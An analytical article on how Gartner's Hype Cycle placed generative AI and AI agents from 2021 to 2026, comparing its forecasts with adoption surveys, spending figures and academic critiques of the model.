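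eDiscovery Today wrote on 16 July that generative AI was "heading toward" the trough. It did not print the chart, which at that point was available only to Gartner's customers and through vendors' licensed copies. SecurityWorldMarket reported on 4 August that generative AI "enters" the trough. Four days later, Today's General Counsel's *Gartner's AI Hype Cycle* (2025), citing eDiscovery Today's founder, Doug Austin, wrote that it had "officially begun its descent". By the end of the month BigDATAwire had it sitting in the trough.

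The ZDNET article that Jikguard copied says in its headline that disillusionment "looms", but its text says the chart places generative AI and synthetic data in the trough. Spotlight AR also reported that generative AI had entered the trough. Generative AI was already there on the chart, so the headline was wrong. "Heading toward" is defensible only if it refers to the bottom of the curve, since Gartner's trough phase includes part of the slope down. Austin expected generative AI to recover and told readers not to panic, because "this happens with pretty much every new technology". Raskino estimated, however, that most of the technologies Gartner tracks never reach the plateau.

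BigDATAwire's article is also hard to check because it covers both the AI edition and Gartner's separate Hype Cycle for Generative AI, often without making clear which one it is describing. For instance, it reports that cloud AI services had faded from the chart, whereas Spotlight AR names computer vision as the only technology to leave the AI edition.

Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said generative AI's slide reflected chief information officers' declining expectations, not their spending on it. Wilkins, in *AI Hype Is Dropping Off a Cliff While Costs Soar, Experts Warn*, reported his remark alongside Gartner's forecast that worldwide IT spending would grow 9.8% in 2025, to more than $5.5 trillion. That total includes all information technology, so it does not show how much companies were spending on generative AI. But Lovelock's distinction explains how a technology can enter the trough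 while its sales are still growing, because buyers may expect less from each project and still pay for more projects.

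## The 2026 edition, and how well the placements have held up

In an article of 1 October 2026 on that year's AI edition, Gartner wrote that the main question for companies had changed from whether they could build with AI to whether they could account for what their AI was doing and what it cost. Concerns about generative AI had likewise shifted from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and earned back their cost. Haritha Khandabattu said such questions lay behind almost everything on the chart.

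The public article does not give the positions of generative AI or AI agents on the curve. It mentions technologies that have matured, sped up or changed position, but it leaves out the chart and gives no phases or forecasts. AI agents were probably still at the peak, since Gartner put agentic AI there on another chart in April. Generative AI was probably still in the trough, where Gartner had placed it in the 2025 edition. Both placements are guesses, because Gartner's charts do not always agree.

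Gartner singled out AI observability as one of the edition's most consequential developments. Ordinary monitoring software detects crashes and slowdowns, but it would miss an AI customer service agent inventing a refund policy. Observability tools collect signals from running AI systems to catch such silent failures and plausible but wrong answers. Governance tools can then use those signals to enforce an organisation's policies. Gartner called the market immature and fragmented, with many products covering only one layer of an AI system.

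On costs, Gartner advised companies to prevent wasteful computing instead of discovering it when the bill arrives. Its suggestions included "intelligence tiering", which presumably means saving the most expensive models for the hardest tasks, and a budget for each session with an automatic cut-off. It admitted that the tools for managing AI costs were also immature and that companies would have to make do with incomplete ones.

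### The figures on agents

Gartner reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also predicted that organisations would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls.

*5 hard truths from the first-ever Agentic AI Hype Cycle*, by the software company Tray.ai, gives a fuller breakdown: 17% of organisations had deployed agents, another 42% planned to within 12 months, and 22% more planned to in the following year. The little over 60% planning to deploy agents are therefore in addition to the 17% that already had, and if every organisation carried out its plan, about 81% would have agents after two years.

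The figures come from Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers and technology executives. They were at least six months old when Gartner wrote that 17% had deployed agents "today", because they had already appeared in a report dated 2 April. The cancellation forecast dates from June 2025. It is compatible with fast adoption because it counts projects, not organisations, and a company that cancels two agent projects and keeps a third still has agents.

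### The Agentic AI and Generative AI editions

The April report was Gartner's first Hype Cycle for Agentic AI and covers more than 30 technologies and practices. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* placed agentic AI as a whole at the peak. Most deployments were narrow, and fully autonomous agents were not ready for most business uses. *The 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI* (2026), an episode of the Gartner ThinkCast podcast, said agentic AI was probably the most hyped technology in enterprise IT.

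This edition has separate entries for the platforms on which companies build and manage AI agents, for agent security and governance, and for controlling agent costs. These entries are spread along the curve, so a company might find that the agents it wants to buy are further along than the tools it needs to supervise them.

Vendors again distributed the report. Hyland advertised its copy by citing the 42% of organisations planning to deploy agents within a year, though it also quoted Gartner's warning that hype was advancing faster than innovation. Tray.ai, which sells software for connecting and automating business systems, stressed Gartner's view that agents would become unmanageable without software to coordinate them. It also repeated a warning about "agent washing", the relabelling of older automation products as AI agents.

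The Hype Cycle for Generative AI divides generative AI into its component technologies. It is dated 20 May 2026, according to Vectara, a company that advertised its listing in that year's Hype Cycles. In its summary, *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner described large language models as the most mature technology on the chart. It expected virtual assistants such as ChatGPT, and applications with generative AI built in, to reach the plateau "soon". If generative AI was still in the trough on the AI edition, Gartner placed the category as a whole behind its best-known products.

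Gartner also predicted that through 2028 at least half of generative AI projects would go over budget because of poor technical design and a lack of operating experience. The Taiwanese article *高德納報告示警* ("Gartner report warns") (葉, 2026) reported that a system ready for daily use could cost orders of magnitude more than its pilot. Running a model was expected to make up at least 70% of its lifetime cost. The article's opening misstated Gartner's "at least half" as "up to half", but gave the figure correctly further down.

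### Penetration above the threshold, position near the peak

In the 2024 edition, Gartner gave foundation models a penetration of 20–50% and rated them early mainstream. That penetration already met its threshold of about 20% for reaching the plateau. Gartner still placed them at the peak, a little before generative AI, and expected them to take another two to five years to reach the plateau.

Generative AI had the same penetration that year, an estimate that seems to have come from a Gartner survey. Six weeks before the edition appeared, Gartner (2024) reported that 29% of 644 respondents in the US, Germany and the UK said their organisations had deployed and were using generative AI, which made it the most frequently deployed kind of AI. Gartner ran the survey in the fourth quarter of 2023, only months after its 2023 edition put penetration at 1–5%.

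The Hype Cycle is poorly suited to a technology that spreads this quickly, because its curve places most adoption after expectations have fallen and partly recovered. That order is reasonable for technologies that companies need years to buy and install. But companies could use foundation models through ready-made interfaces, without training anything themselves, as Arun Chandrasekaran's 2024 profile explains. Adoption passed 20% while expectations were still near their highest, and no single point on the curve can show both.

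The same thing may be happening with AI agents. Their penetration in early 2026 was 17%, just short of the 20% threshold, yet Gartner had them at the peak. If even a tenth of the organisations planning to deploy agents within a year did so, agents would pass the threshold too.

Gartner's definition of the plateau also requires proven benefits, and a technology that many companies use without clear results does not yet have them. This is a fair defence of the placements, but it means clients can learn little from the penetration figures about how close a technology is to the plateau.

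### Four forecasts of two to five years

In 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, Gartner forecast that generative AI would reach the plateau in two to five years, so the expected date moved later with each new forecast.

| AI edition | Period in which generative AI would reach the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2023–2026 |
| 2023 | 2025–2028 |
| 2024 | 2026–2029 |
| 2025 | 2027–2030 |

The first and last periods do not overlap, so at least one of those two forecasts must be wrong. Judged by adoption alone, the 2021 forecast was right and the three later ones were too slow, because Gartner's own survey found 29% deployment by the end of 2023. If the plateau also requires proven benefits, the 2021 forecast was probably wrong and the later ones could still prove right.

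In October 2023, Gartner made a much bolder forecast that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or programming interfaces, or deployed applications that contained generative AI. This is hard to reconcile with its Hype Cycle from less than three months earlier, which predicted that generative AI would reach about 20% adoption in mid-2025 at the earliest. Both could be right only if adoption then rose fourfold in about a year and a half.

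That forecast's starting point, under 5% in 2023, was probably too low as well, since Gartner found 29% in the same quarter. The test for counting as a user was easy to pass, because an enterprise only had to have used a model.

On those terms the forecast has probably come true, or nearly so. The consulting firm McKinsey found in its *The State of AI* surveys that 71% of respondents' organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one business function in mid-2024, and 79% a year later. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found far lower use of AI of any kind, at 3.7% of firms in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. The Bureau asked firms of every size, most of them small, whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Gartner's forecast was about enterprises, so McKinsey's surveys are the better comparison, though their respondents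 may be keener on AI than average.

By 2025 Gartner had raised its forecast to more than 95% of enterprises by 2028, according to *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, a blog post by the software company Pragmatic Coders.

Use on this scale can still be shallow. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. About 11% did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. An organisation where one department drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user in McKinsey's survey but not among Gartner's 22%. Gartner's low figure helps explain why its analysts were slow to move generative AI towards the plateau.

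### In the trough, but not out of fashion

Gartner defines the trough as the period when a technology becomes unfashionable and the press loses interest, and little of what happened in 2025 and 2026 fits that definition. Late in 2025, *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'*, a Financial Times column on FT中文网, described generative AI as sliding into the trough, though ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

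Spending and revenue grew quickly too. Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI to grow by 49.5% in 2026, to $2.7 trillion (Kitson, 2026). Much of this goes on chips, servers and devices, which technology companies often buy in the hope of future demand. Gartner's narrower forecast, that the market for AI platforms and models would grow by 63% in 2026, is more relevant (Gartner, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024.

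The technology also kept improving. In July 2025, a month after Gartner released the edition that put generative AI in the trough, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Gartner's July 2026 summary of the Generative AI edition, Chandrasekaran said the technology was evolving at an unprecedented pace, "matched only by the surrounding hype".

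Business buyers, however, were often disappointed. In October, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reported that very few organisations thought AI had brought them the productivity and savings they were aiming for. A company can gain a good deal from AI and still miss its goals, especially if it set them when expectations were highest, so the 3% doesn't measure how many companies benefited. But a gap between goals and results is what Gartner means by disillusionment. In *How to get over the AI hype hangover*, Nasila (2026), chief data and analytics officer at the South African bank FirstRand, wrote that generative AI had once felt like magic but that companies were now testing it against business results and often finding that it fell short.

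The boom in spending also does not show whether the placements have held up. Gartner (2026) warned that if providers kept up their pace of investment, more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that owners might have to write down the value of what they built. Gartner calculated that AI data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

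Gartner's best defence of where it placed generative AI is that the curve tracks expectations. Gartner says it gauges them through surveys and conversations with clients and suppliers. On this view, Olympiad medals don't show that the placement is wrong, and neither does the use of ChatGPT, since most of its users are private individuals. Investment by data centre owners reflects their own hopes, not those of the companies that buy AI from them. Rising sales to those companies are also compatible with the trough, given Lovelock's distinction between what buyers expect and what they spend.

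The reply holds for disappointment among business buyers, which the surveys support, but not for the parts of Gartner's definition about fashion and the press. It also makes the placement hard for outsiders to check, because Gartner's conversations with clients are confidential.

### Do technologies follow the curve at all?

Researchers have asked whether the Hype Cycle describes a real pattern. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer objected that the model adds expectations and maturity together, although they measure different things and Gartner gives no mathematical reason for combining them. The 2024 position of foundation models is an example of this problem.

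In *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert compared the model with Gartner's own records of where it had placed technologies and found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers study peaks, disappointments and recoveries within established models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, carried out a simpler check in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He followed more than 200 technologies through the Emerging Technologies editions since 2000. Over 50 appeared only once. Of those that Gartner tracked for several years, about a fifth became obsolete before reaching mainstream success. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, went through the cycle roughly as expected. Some important technologies, such as the software that lets one server do the work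 of several, barely appeared.

*Artificial Intelligence Is Losing Hype*, an article in The Economist (2024), estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many others become widely used without the disappointment. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover and four in ten do, which is close to Raskino's estimate for the innovations Gartner tracks.

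Not every technology that leaves a Gartner chart has failed, which weakens counts based on the charts. The 2024 AI edition, for example, dropped three entries. Gartner merged operational AI systems into AI engineering, moved data labelling to another Hype Cycle, and removed AI maker and teaching kits "due to a lack of hype". If Gartner removes technologies once the hype has faded, its charts will miss some that recover later, and the share that completes the cycle will look too low.

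Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine avoided this difficulty in *Comparing Technological Hype Cycles* (2013) by studying three cases directly: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot. How well a field coped with disappointment depended partly on how expectations for particular projects interacted with broader hopes for the technology.

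The Economist's six-in-ten figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that generative AI will fail to recover, because it averages over very different technologies, many of which had few users when they fell into the trough. Generative AI's penetration was already above Gartner's threshold for the plateau when it entered the trough.
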